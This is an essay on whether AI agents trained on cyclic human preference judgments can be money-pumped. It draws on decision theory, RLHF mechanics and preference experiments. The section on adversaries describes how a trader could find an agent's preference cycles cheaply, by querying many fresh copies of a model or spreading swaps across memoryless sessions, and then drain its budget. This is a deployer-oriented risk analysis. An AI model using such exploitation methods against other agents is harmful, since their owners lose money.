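# Can agents trained on cyclic human judgments be money-pumped?

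## Preference cycles, money pumps and training on human judgments

A money pump is a series of trade offers, each of which an agent accepts, that returns the agent to what it had at the start with less money. Philosophers and economists have argued about money pumps since the 1950s, mostly to work out what consistent preferences require. The idea now also matters in engineering, because developers train AI systems on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Those judgments can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If the trained system's own choices have the same cycle, and someone lets it buy, sell or negotiate, could a counterparty drain its budget through swaps that each look like an improvement?

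Suppose an agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader offers C in exchange for A plus 10 cents, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B in exchange for C plus 10 cents, and the agent accepts again. Finally, the trader offers A in exchange for B plus 10 cents. After this third trade, the agent has A again but has lost 30 cents. The trader can repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds cost the agent $30. Ending up with A and 30 cents less is a *dominated outcome* because the agent could have kept both A and the money by refusing every trade.

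Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent that strictly prefers C to A must prefer it by some amount, so it would still prefer C after making some payment, perhaps a tiny one. One payment is enough for the pump to work, and in Gustafsson's version the first two swaps are free and the agent pays only for the last. Willingness to pay is a reasonable assumption for an ideally rational person, but it should be tested in a machine, because a system that picks C over A when both are free may behave differently when the offer mentions a price.

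An agent *prefers* A to B if it tends to choose A when A and B are the only options. Its preferences are *transitive* if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A *preference cycle* is a set of pairwise preferences that runs in a circle, like the one above. Every cycle breaks transitivity, but transitivity can fail without a cycle. For example, someone might prefer A to B and B to C, yet be indifferent between A and C. The pump described above would stop at the swap from A to C, because this person has no reason to pay for it, though they might accept it for free.

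### Ten consistent raters, one cyclic majority

Imagine ten people who rank three responses to the same prompt. Three of them rank the responses A-B-C, from best to worst. Four rank them B-C-A, and three rank them C-A-B. Counting the votes on each pair gives this:

| Pair | 3 raters (A-B-C) | 4 raters (B-C-A) | 3 raters (C-A-B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 6 to 4 |
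| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 7 to 3 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 7 to 3 |

Majorities of raters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each rater has a consistent ranking and so could not be money-pumped. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the underlying observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century.

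Disagreement among the raters produces a cycle only if the three rankings are rotations of one another. If the last three raters switched from C-A-B to C-B-A, B would beat both A and C by 7 to 3 and the cycle would be gone. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) works through the original three rankings with arbitrary group sizes, and the cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half of the raters. If one group makes up more than half, its ranking wins every vote.

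A single rater's preferences can be cyclic too. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, points out that the Condorcet pattern can arise within one person who compares options in several respects and chooses whichever wins in most of them. A rater who looks at accuracy, tone and brevity could do this without noticing. One of Rabinowicz's examples has a hundred options and a hundred respects, with ninety-nine respects favouring each step round the cycle. So a cycle can occur even when nearly all respects agree on each step, at least when there are many options.

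Small differences can have the same effect. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who likes sweet coffee but prefers less sugar when they can't taste the difference. They can't distinguish one lump from two, or two from three, so they prefer one to two and two to three. But three lumps taste noticeably sweeter than one, so they prefer three to one.

### How comparisons train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its basic form, it starts from a language model that can already follow instructions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

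Developers first collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most teams then discard the strength of the judgment and keep only which response won. The winner may still be a bad answer, since the rater only preferred it to the alternative shown.

Next, developers fit a model to these comparisons. Usually this is a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and gives the response one score. Developers adjust the model so that winning responses tend to score higher than losing ones, typically using the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. Some developers instead use a *pairwise preference model*, which takes two responses together and predicts which one a rater would choose, without scoring either one separately.

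The last step trains the *policy*, the system's rule for choosing what to output. The system generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose training method later systems followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and about 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

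The usual procedure pools comparisons from many raters, so the ten people above would contribute thirty rows of data with nothing to show that they fall into three camps. Lambert warns that measured preferences may not be transitive, and that low agreement between raters may hide real differences that the model averages rather than resolves.

AI models now supply some of the comparisons used in training, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI data for the latest systems. Replacing people with AI judges does not obviously remove preference cycles, since Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier work that found them in AI-generated comparisons too. Current training also has many more stages than the 2022 recipe, including rewards for answers that a program can check, and those stages shape the agent's choices without any rater comparing answers.

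### The judgments, the fitted model and the agent

A cycle can therefore appear in three places: the human judgments, the model that developers fit to them, and the choices the finished agent makes when somebody offers it trades. A cycle in one may not carry over to the next, so cyclic human judgments don't by themselves show that the agent's choices will be cyclic.

A reward model's ranking of A, B and C cannot contain a cycle, because its scores are numbers and three numbers cannot each be larger than the next all the way round a circle. But Pásztor and colleagues point out that the ranking depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect. Suppose the ten raters compared A with B and B with C, but never C with A. The reward model then puts A on top, and a policy that simply maximises the score outputs A every time, although seven of the ten raters would have picked C over A. If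 the missing pair were A and B, the winner would be B, and if it were B and C, the winner would be C, so the model's top choice is arbitrary.

A pairwise preference model can keep the cycle, with its splits of 6 to 4, 7 to 3 and 7 to 3, but a policy trained on that model may not inherit the cycle in any simple form. One common training target, the minimax winner, is usually a random mixture of responses, chosen so that no other policy beats it more than half the time. We can't infer whether an agent would trade A for C from the proportions in which it outputs A, B and C.

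Because of that gap between writing responses and accepting trades, a reward model also offers less protection against money pumps than it seems to. Its scores cannot form a cycle among the responses to a single prompt, but each trade in a series is a different prompt. The first might be "You hold A, will you pay 10 cents for C?", followed by the same question about trading C for B, and then B for A. The reward model can score "yes" above "no" on all three prompts, so an agent trained on its scores could in principle pay for every trade and end up holding A again.

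A cycle in the agent's preferences doesn't have to come from the raters, either. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to choose between two items at a time, covering every pair in sets of 50 jokes, moral dilemmas, US cities and atomic isotopes. They presented each pair in both orders, with four different wordings and random labels, to separate real inconsistency from biases such as favouring the first option. If one ranking plus random noise explained the choices, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Even with wording and order held fixed, every model broke this rule on every task by more than noise could explain.

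Some of the violations are cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But choices can break the rule without forming a cycle. For example, they break it if A is chosen over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent of the time, even though A still comes out ahead of C. The study therefore shows that inconsistency is widespread and that a smaller number of violations are true cycles, but it doesn't count those cycles, and it involved no trades or money.

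The result for cities is probably the most useful one here, because cities have a correct order by population, so differences in values among human raters are unlikely to explain the inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it held several consistent rankings and switched among them from answer to answer, as in the ten-rater example but within a single model. The number of rankings varies a lot between models. On the moral dilemmas, their method found the equivalent of almost five in DeepSeek-R1 14B and only one in Gemma 4 31B.

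*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. It recovers several models' preferences from the raw scores they assign to the options on a menu. The models looked much like textbook rational agents in how they responded to economic content, and their failures came from features of the menu that should have made no economic difference. This is only partly reassuring, because a trader dealing with an agent controls many of those features.

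### What the argument was first meant to show

The money-pump argument first appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), who credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, Mr. S. can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 outweighs the extra prestige. The department head, who knows this, sells him the associate post for $25 and then the full professorship for another $25. The department head then tells him that the assistant post, which he prefers to the full professorship, is still available.

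Davidson and colleagues' argument that cyclic preferences are irrational comes just before the bribes and does not depend on a trader. They hold that a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Whichever of the three jobs Mr. S. picks, he prefers one of the others, so he cannot choose rationally.

Philosophers still dispute whether cyclic preferences are irrational. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) discusses the view that exploitability is only a sign of irrationality, which would be there even if nobody could exploit it. Levy objects that preferences between pairs do not settle what someone prefers when all the options are available. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home (which would seem cowardly), and staying at home to Rome. Offered all three at once, he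 can happily go to Rome, which will look cultured rather than cowardly.

Rabinowicz splits the traditional position into two claims: that a trader can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, and that this proves the preferences irrational. Rabinowicz accepts the first and doubts the second. The first matters more to anyone who deploys an agent, because exploitation costs money, but the philosophers' debate does not settle whether a particular machine can be exploited. An agent with cyclic preferences might avoid exploitation through foresight (choosing now based on what it predicts it will choose later) or resolute choice (making a plan and sticking to it).

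An agent can also lose money without having cyclic preferences. Davidson and colleagues noted that a single choice is only evidence of a lasting preference, since Mr. S. might have changed his mind between offers. Language models often give different answers to the same question, which makes their lasting preferences even harder to infer from single choices. A model with no preferences that accepted each paid swap at random, half the time, would complete all three trades in one of every eight attempts on average and lose 30 cents.

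## What an adversary needs for the pump to work

The pump that took 30 cents from the agent relied on five conditions:

- The agent's preferences stay fixed during the trades.
- The agent will pay for each swap.
- Its past trades do not change its next choice.
- The adversary can find the cycle cheaply.
- The adversary controls the order of the offers.

If one of them fails, an agent can have cyclic preferences and still keep its money.

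Philosophers mostly stipulate that preferences stay fixed. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson holds them constant through every example. Some critics reply that agents should be free to revise their preferences. Gustafsson answers that if an agent has to drop its cyclic preferences to escape, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. That result is acceptable to a company that deploys an agent, because the company keeps its money. People seem to avoid being pumped indefinitely. Gustafsson cites Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) for the finding that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously, and *Real-world examples of money-pumping*, an online post, describes looking for a real case on and off for a few months without finding one. Language models may be easier targets because their parameters normally stay the same between updates. A cycle that is there today will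 probably be there tomorrow, although earlier parts of a conversation can shift an answer.

The agent also has to keep paying as its money runs down. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, says the payments must not reverse the agent's preferences at any stage. In the ten-cent pump, the agent must prefer C less 10 cents to A, then B less 20 cents to C less 10 cents, and then A less 30 cents to B less 20 cents. An agent that grows more careful as its balance falls will stop partway. An agent that names its own price can also limit its losses. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, notes that someone who pays $1 on the first round, 50 cents on the second, 25 cents on the third and so on would never lose all their money (the total stays below $2), so the trader has to insist on the original price.

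An agent that remembers selling A this morning could refuse to buy it back this afternoon. The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises this objection, using the example of someone with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings who foresees the pump and refuses to trade. The title slightly overstates what Gustafsson assumes, which is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Gustafsson calls this *decision-tree separability*. An agent with a perfect memory can satisfy it, as long as the agent treats what it could have had earlier as irrelevant.

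To find the cycle, the adversary has to ask the agent to choose between pairs of options. Three options make three pairs, and fifty make 1,225. If the agent always gives the same answer, one question per pair is enough. If its answers vary, the adversary has to repeat each question, about 100 times to tell a 60-40 split from an even one and about 20 times for a 70-30 split (taking two standard errors as the test). If an agent's choices split 6 to 4, 7 to 3 and 7 to 3, as the ten raters' votes did, an adversary could confirm the cycle with about 140 questions, which would cost $1.40 at an assumed cent per question. Searching every pair among fifty options, at 100 questions each, would cost $1,225. The adversary could avoid most of that cost if it can guess where to look, for instance among options that are each best in a different respect.

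If the agent starts with A, the trader must offer C first, because the agent prefers A to B and would turn B down. The trader must also show the agent only two options at a time. As Rabinowicz points out, an agent that saw all the outcomes together would not choose A less 30 cents over A. A competing seller can also disrupt the pump by offering the agent A for B at no charge just before the trader tries to sell the same swap.

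### How much the agent can lose per circuit

An agent's *preference strength* for X over Y is the log-odds that it chooses X when offered the two. If it chooses X with probability p, the strength is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is zero if the agent is equally likely to choose either, positive if it usually chooses X, and negative if it usually chooses Y. The *cycle sum* is the total of the preference strengths around a cycle.

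To put a price on this, assume that one unit of log-odds is worth one dollar to the agent, and that it accepts a swap whenever its preference strength for the new item exceeds the price. A trader who takes the agent from A to C, then to B and back to A can charge up to the preference strength at each step:

- price of C for A < strength of C over A
- price of B for C < strength of B over C
- price of A for B < strength of A over B

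Adding the three lines shows that the total price of a circuit must be less than the cycle sum. With the ten raters' splits, the strengths are ln(7/3), ln(7/3) and ln(6/4), or about 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41. Before rounding, they add up to 2.10, so the agent pays at most $2.10 per circuit. At that price, an agent with $100 could complete 47 circuits.

If a single score explains the agent's choices, each preference strength is the difference between two scores, and the differences around any cycle add up to zero. Suppose A scores 1.0, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.1. Moving from A to C is worth −0.9 to the agent, from C to B +0.5, and from B to A +0.4, for a total of zero. At a dollar per point, the trader would have to pay the agent more than 90 cents to take C and could then recover less than 90 cents from the other two swaps. The trader can't profit from any cycle, in either direction, whatever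 the scores are.

The same arithmetic shows that a trader who is willing to pay for one of the swaps doesn't need a preference cycle. In the earlier example of inconsistent but not cyclic choices, the agent chose A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent and A over C 70 percent. The preference strengths are 1.39, 1.39 and 0.85, and the first two add up to far more than the third. The trader pays the agent 86 cents to swap A for C, charges $1.38 to swap C for B and $1.38 to swap B for A, and makes $1.90. So under this pricing assumption, ruling out losses requires checking that the cycle sums are zero or close to it, not just that the agent has no preference cycles.

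Log-odds measure how reliably an agent chooses something, not how much it would pay for it, so the $2.10 is an illustration. Someone who always takes a 10-cent discount has infinite log-odds in favour of the discount, yet it is worth 10 cents to them. The $2.10 assumes a dollar per unit of log-odds, and at a cent per unit it would be 2.1 cents. The zero for a single score holds at any fixed exchange rate, but it can fail if the price an agent will pay doesn't rise in proportion to its log-odds. To find out what an agent will pay, an evaluator has to offer it trades with prices attached.

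The online essay *Money pumping* claims more generally that an agent is vulnerable only to the extent that it departs from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. These are the standard conditions under which an agent's choices maximise the expected value of a single score. For swaps between pairs of items, the cycle sum is a natural measure of that departure.

### How foresight stops the standard pump

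So far the agent has treated each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance. In the tree below, which follows Gustafsson's version of the pump, only the last swap costs money.

```
Offer 1: swap A for C
|-- refuse: end with A
`-- accept: now hold C
    Offer 2: swap C for B
    |-- refuse: end with C
    `-- accept: now hold B
        Offer 3: swap B for A, price 10 cents
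        |-- refuse: end with B
        `-- accept: end with A, 10 cents poorer
```

An agent with foresight can solve this by *backward induction*, working out the last choice first and using the answer to decide the earlier ones.

1. At offer 3 the agent would choose between B and A less 10 cents. It prefers A even at that price, so it would accept.
2. At offer 2, accepting therefore leads to A less 10 cents, and refusing leaves it with C. It prefers C, so it would refuse.
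3. At offer 1, accepting therefore leads to C, and refusing leaves it with A. It prefers C, so it accepts.

The agent makes one free swap, ends up with C, which it prefers to A, and stops. The trader earns nothing. If every swap cost 10 cents, the agent would pay 10 cents once, for something it wanted.

Rabinowicz argued in 1995, as the philosopher Edward McClennen had before him, that foresight protects agents with cyclic preferences in this way. In 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that works even on agents with foresight. An agent can end the standard pump by refusing an offer, but in the new version the trader makes exactly three offers and repeats any that the agent refuses. Refusing the first swap no longer secures A, because the agent can predict that it will accept the next two offers and end up with B. It can also predict that if it accepts the first swap, it will end up back at A with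 less money. It still prefers that to B, so it accepts all three offers.

This reasoning has a gap because it requires the agent to assume that it would choose sensibly even after mistakenly refusing an offer. An agent that doubted this might predict different later choices, and the argument for accepting the first offer would no longer hold.

### A pump that works on agents with foresight

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) closes most of that gap with the Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson's book also uses. The agent holds A and knows all the offers in advance.

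```
Offer 1: pay 10 cents to keep A, with no further offers
|-- accept: end with A, 10 cents poorer
`-- refuse: still hold A
    Offer 2: swap A for B
    |-- accept: end with B
    `-- refuse: still hold A
        Offer 3: swap A for C
        |-- accept: end with C
        `-- refuse: end with A
```

The agent pays 10 cents at offer 1, even though it already has A, to avoid its own later choices. If it reached offer 3, it would swap A for C, because it prefers C. At offer 2, it would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and it prefers B. That makes offer 1 a choice between A less 10 cents and B. The agent prefers A even after paying, so the trader gets the money without having to part with B or C.

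Every acceptance here ends the trading, so the agent doesn't have to predict what it would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove by contradiction that refusing offer 1 is not rational. Suppose it is rational. The agent then reaches offer 2 without having made a mistake, so it can still expect to choose rationally. Suppose refusing offer 2 is also rational. The agent then reaches offer 3, still without a mistake, and takes C. But it preferred B to C and could have had B at offer 2, so refusing offer 2 was not rational. The agent would therefore take B at offer 2, so refusing offer 1 leads to B. But the agent could have had A less 10 cents, which it prefers to B, so refusing offer 1 was not rational either.

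The method extends to cycles of any length. It can also take much more money if small price differences don't change the agent's preferences between items. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's version, each offer costs a cent more than the next, and the agent pays over a million dollars at the first step. That requires about a hundred million offers, so a short version with bigger steps is more realistic. Using the dollar assumption and the raters' splits, the trader could threaten to sell C for 84 cents at offer 3 and B for $1.68 at offer 2, and ask for $2.08 at offer 1. Each price exceeds the next by slightly less than the matching preference strength, so the agent pays the $2.08. The cycle sum therefore still limits what the trader can get from one pass through the cycle, but the agent pays the whole amount at once.

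Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump reverses an earlier design from Rabinowicz (2001), *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*. The earlier design also avoids the disputed assumption about trusting oneself after a mistake, but its agent misses a gain instead of paying. The trader offers the agent B plus 10 cents for A, then C plus another 10 cents for B, then A plus another 10 cents for C. Accepting everything would return the agent to A with 30 cents more. But each swap is for something it likes less, and 10 cents is too little to make up for that. Working backwards, the agent would refuse the third offer, so it would refuse the second, and so it refuses the first. It forgoes 30 cents, which its owner might regret, but no adversary has a reason to set this up because the trader would be the one paying.

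Dougherty's pump works without backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The trader offers a unit of C for a unit of A plus a small payment, then B for C, then A for B. The agent prefers the result of accepting each offer to the result of refusing it, whatever it does about the other two. After accepting all three, it again has one unit of each but less money.

This needs no prediction about later choices, so it works against both short-sighted and far-sighted agents, but it applies in fewer cases. The goods must come in units, and the agent's preferences between them must not depend on how many it already has, which rules out the three jobs offered to Mr. S. Dougherty also assumes that accepting one offer does not cause the agent to accept or refuse another. If refusing the first swap would lead the agent to refuse the rest, it is choosing between its original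 holdings and the same holdings with less money, so it should refuse. A language model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers might behave like this, but if it accepted the first swap, the same tendency would lead it to keep accepting and lose money.

### Sticking to a plan

The other escape is resolute choice. An agent facing the upfront pump could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that decision even when it would prefer to accept offer 3. It would then end with A and all its money. Gustafsson distinguishes six ways an agent might do this and rejects all of them as defences of cyclic preferences.

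| How the agent keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its preference when the time comes | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | It has given up the cyclic preferences, so the argument against them succeeds |
| It becomes unable to deviate | Making a plan does not remove an ability, and tying one's own hands is an extra option that the original problem lacks |
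| It has a higher-level preference for being steadfast | A preference like that belongs with its other preferences from the start |
| It cares whether it reached an outcome by keeping to the plan | Having once made a plan is no reason to follow it, and a chance already lost is a sunk cost |
| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers not to | This fails in the upfront pump, because the agent does prefer to deviate |

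One defense of resolute choice, which Gustafsson takes from the philosopher David Gauthier, is that following the plan leads to a better result than never having made it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason when the agent made the plan but no longer is one at offer 3, where the agent can simply have C. McClennen, as Rabinowicz reads him, sees the plan as a compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves that benefits them all. One commenter on *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* rejects decision-tree separability outright, arguing that to succeed in some decision problems, an agent must care about branches it can no longer reach.

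Rabinowicz's own position, probably the most useful one for a developer, is that all these pumps work only on agents that decide about each offer separately. An agent that made one decision about the whole series would not choose to pay for what it already had. The money-pump argument is then a reason to avoid preference cycles only if the agent will decide one offer at a time. Rabinowicz adds that deciding everything at once is often impractical, because it means considering complicated combinations of choices, and the agent's self-control may not reach far enough into the future.

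Most of Gustafsson's objections concern whether a resolute agent is rational, but a company can accept an irrational agent that keeps its money. Arif Ahmed proposes that agents avoid, where they can, any choice that might lead to an outcome they would reject if they considered all the outcomes together. When Gustafsson objects that the argument for paying in the upfront pump still applies to such agents, Ahmed replies that they nevertheless avoid exploitation. Gustafsson rightly calls this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, but it does answer the deployer's question of whether the agent can be exploited. The objection that binding oneself in advance is an extra option is also much weaker in engineering. Gustafsson notes that the option could cost too much to be attractive, but a developer can build the restriction in before any trader appears and can charge for it.

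A plan helps only if the agent keeps to it. Gustafsson describes a "naive" chooser that considers all the outcomes of the standard pump, decides that B is acceptable and makes the first two swaps to get it. At offer 3 it reconsiders, finds that A is no longer available for free, and pays for it. An AI agent that writes a sensible plan and then reconsiders at every step could lose money in the same way.

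The content of the plan matters too. Suppose an agent's only rule is never to buy back something it has already had if that would leave it with less money than before. In the ten-cent pump, it swaps A for C and C for B, then refuses the third offer. This stops the cycle, but the agent has paid 20 cents to end up with B, which it likes less than the A it started with.

### When the smallest payment is too large

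A pump needs a payment small enough for the agent to accept. The online post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that there may be no such payment. For example, an agent might prefer C to A by so little that it would not pay even a cent for the swap, in a market where a cent is the smallest possible charge.

Gustafsson's answer is to charge the agent a *chance* of paying. If a swap is worth a tenth of a cent to the agent, the trader can ask for a 1-in-20 chance of paying one cent, which costs the agent a twentieth of a cent on average. The trader collects only occasionally, but risks nothing. The post's author replies that arbitrarily small chances need not exist either, because a physical device has to produce them, and some probabilities are too small to produce with any number of coin flips. A commenter suggests that a winning lottery ticket, at about one in a billion, is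 rare enough for practical purposes. The author answers that only the agent can decide what is small enough for it.

This helps very little because, as the author concedes, an agent with preferences that weak is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C.

The trader's own costs are a more serious limit. If a unit of log-odds is worth only a cent to the agent, a circuit with a cycle sum of 2.10 brings in at most 2.1 cents, so the trader profits only if the three swaps cost less than 0.7 cents each on average. Even a cycle that isn't worth exploiting may harm the agent's owner. According to the post, such an agent would go round the cycle any number of times if the swaps were free. In a deployed system, every circuit uses computing time and perhaps incurs transaction fees, so the agent can waste its owner's money.

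### Artificial agents

Many AI agents start each session with no record of the last one. Such an agent can't notice on Wednesday that it is buying back what it sold on Monday, or keep to a plan it made on Monday. A trader who spreads the three swaps over three sessions therefore meets the third condition without doing anything more, unless the agent's owner keeps a record of its trades and gives the agent access to it.

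An agent also rarely knows which offers are coming. Philosophers insist that a convincing pump must work on an agent that does know, because losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. But the owner loses the money either way, so the simple pump that philosophers find unconvincing may be the one to worry about most. More foresight would not remove the risk. A short-sighted agent falls for the standard pump but refuses to pay 10 cents to keep what it already has. A far-sighted agent avoids the standard pump but pays the 10 cents if it expects the later offers, and a dishonest trader may be able to make it expect them. An adversary who can tell which kind of agent it is dealing with can choose the pump to match, or use Dougherty's version if the goods allow it.

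Finding a cycle is cheaper per victim when many agents run on the same model. An adversary with access to that model can put the same question to a hundred fresh copies, none of which knows about the others, whereas a human customer would notice the repetition. The adversary can also work out the highest price the model will accept before making a real offer. The $1,225 search through fifty options costs about $1.23 per victim if it is spread over a thousand deployments of the model. Different owners give their agents different instructions, which may change the answers, so a cautious adversary would recheck the three pairs in the cycle before trading with each agent.

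## Checking the human judgments for cycles

Developers can look for cycles in the comparisons that raters made before training began, whereas an adversary has to find them by questioning the finished agent. An apparent cycle in the comparisons can mean that one rater really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It can also mean that raters' individually consistent rankings combine into a cyclic majority, as the ten raters' rankings do, or that raters guessed on close calls and their guesses happened to form a cycle.

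Guessing produces a lot of cycles. A rater who tosses a coin for each of three pairs gives circular answers a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2011) proves that someone who forms a fresh, random impression of both options for every comparison, and picks whichever seems better, produces a cycle at most 8 times in 27. If developers repeat the questions, guesses average out, but a cyclic majority of consistent people stays cyclic.

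### Early experiments on individuals

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students (27 percent) preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Each time, the partner they preferred was better in two of the three respects (intelligence, looks and wealth), which is how Rabinowicz explains cycles within one person.

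The majority preferences of the whole class were also cyclic, but only because of those 17 students. The first partner beat the second by 39 to 23, the second beat the third by 57 to 5, and the third beat the first by 33 to 29. Without the 17 students, the second partner would have beaten the first by 23 to 22 and the third by 40 to 5.

No student gave the reverse cycle, but this isn't strong evidence against guessing. If every student had answered each pair at random, with odds set by the class totals, about 19 would have given the observed cycle and only one the reverse. Each student answered each pair once, so we can't use the counts to distinguish stable cyclic preferences from chance.

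In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) repeatedly asked students to choose between pairs of gambles. The five gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences in the odds were hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

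Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern came back for five weekly sessions. They judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers hard to remember. One student took the bigger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the gamble with the best odds over the one with the biggest prize 85 percent of the time. For five of the eight, Tversky's statistical test rejected the idea that the student had one consistent ranking and sometimes strayed from it.

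In a second experiment, students chose between applicants to a college. Tversky again selected the students who showed the pattern (15 of 36) and adjusted the applicants' scores to suit each student. Of the triples they judged, 30.7 percent were circular, compared with 19.9 percent expected from consistent rankings plus noise. None of the students had noticed that their choices were circular, and some flatly denied that this was possible.

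These figures don't show how common cycles are, because Tversky chose the people and tuned the options. When another 36 students saw gambles with the same prizes but wider gaps in the odds, the number showing the pattern fell from 13 to 6. Tversky also lists seven earlier studies, including May's, that had found no significant violation.

Still, people who rate AI responses could easily follow a similar rule. They might pick the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the better-written one otherwise. This rule produces a cycle if three answers become slightly more accurate and slightly worse written from one to the next, and the difference in accuracy is obvious only between the first and the third.

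### The dispute over noise

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data from Tversky's gambles with a corrected statistical test, and only one of the violations remained significant. Twenty years later, a Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson again supported Tversky. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object that the Bayesian comparison left out the simple possibility that a person's ranking is consistent at every moment but changes from day to day.

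Their example is a doctoral student who keeps offering an adviser a choice of two meeting places. The adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 20 of 30 cases. The adviser always picks the nearer place, but teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The preferences are consistent on any one day, and the cycle appears only when the days are pooled, as in the ten-rater problem.

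With three options, Regenwetter and colleagues' test for this involves adding up the share of choices that follow the cycle at each step. Someone with a consistent ranking on any given day can agree with at most two of the three steps, so the total can't exceed 2, however much the ranking changes between days. Random slips only lower this limit, provided they are equally likely on every pair. Someone who follows the cycle every time would score 3. The adviser's total is exactly 2, as is the ten raters' total (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7).

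The student described above, who took the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, reaches 2.15 on the worst triple. With 20 answers per pair, the excess over 2 is smaller than the sampling error. Two of Tversky's other students reach 2.35, which is harder to attribute to chance, although it is the highest of many totals one could compute.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 sets of data in which many people each judged the same options. Twelve sets exceeded the limits. Four of those twelve did so by a statistically significant amount, about as many as a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce. They conclude that consistent preferences can explain most of the supposed evidence for cycles.

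I would not read this as showing that cyclic people are rare, since group totals are a blunt instrument.

In May's class, more than a quarter of the students gave circular answers, yet the total is only 2.08. Passing the test means that the data can be explained without cyclic people, which is weaker than showing that there are none. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to provoke cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern even after allowing for noise. Stable cycles in one person therefore seem to be unusual in ordinary choices but possible to provoke, which matters if an adversary picks the options.

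### How common cyclic majorities should be

A group's majority preferences can be cyclic even when each member ranks the responses consistently, as long as the members disagree. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) simulated groups divided at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 percent of the groups had a cyclic majority.

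The number of raters has little effect on how often random rankings produce a cycle. If three raters each pick one of the six rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations give a cyclic majority, or 5.6 percent. With an unlimited number of raters, the figure rises only to about 8.8 percent.

The number of responses matters much more. Liu and colleagues prove that, with *n* responses and any fixed number of raters from three upwards, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

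1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches certainty as responses are added, even if the same three people do all the rating. The reason is that the number of triples grows quickly. Four responses contain 4 triples and ten contain 120, so at 5.6 percent each, three random raters would produce an average of 0.2 cyclic triples among four responses and 6.7 among ten.

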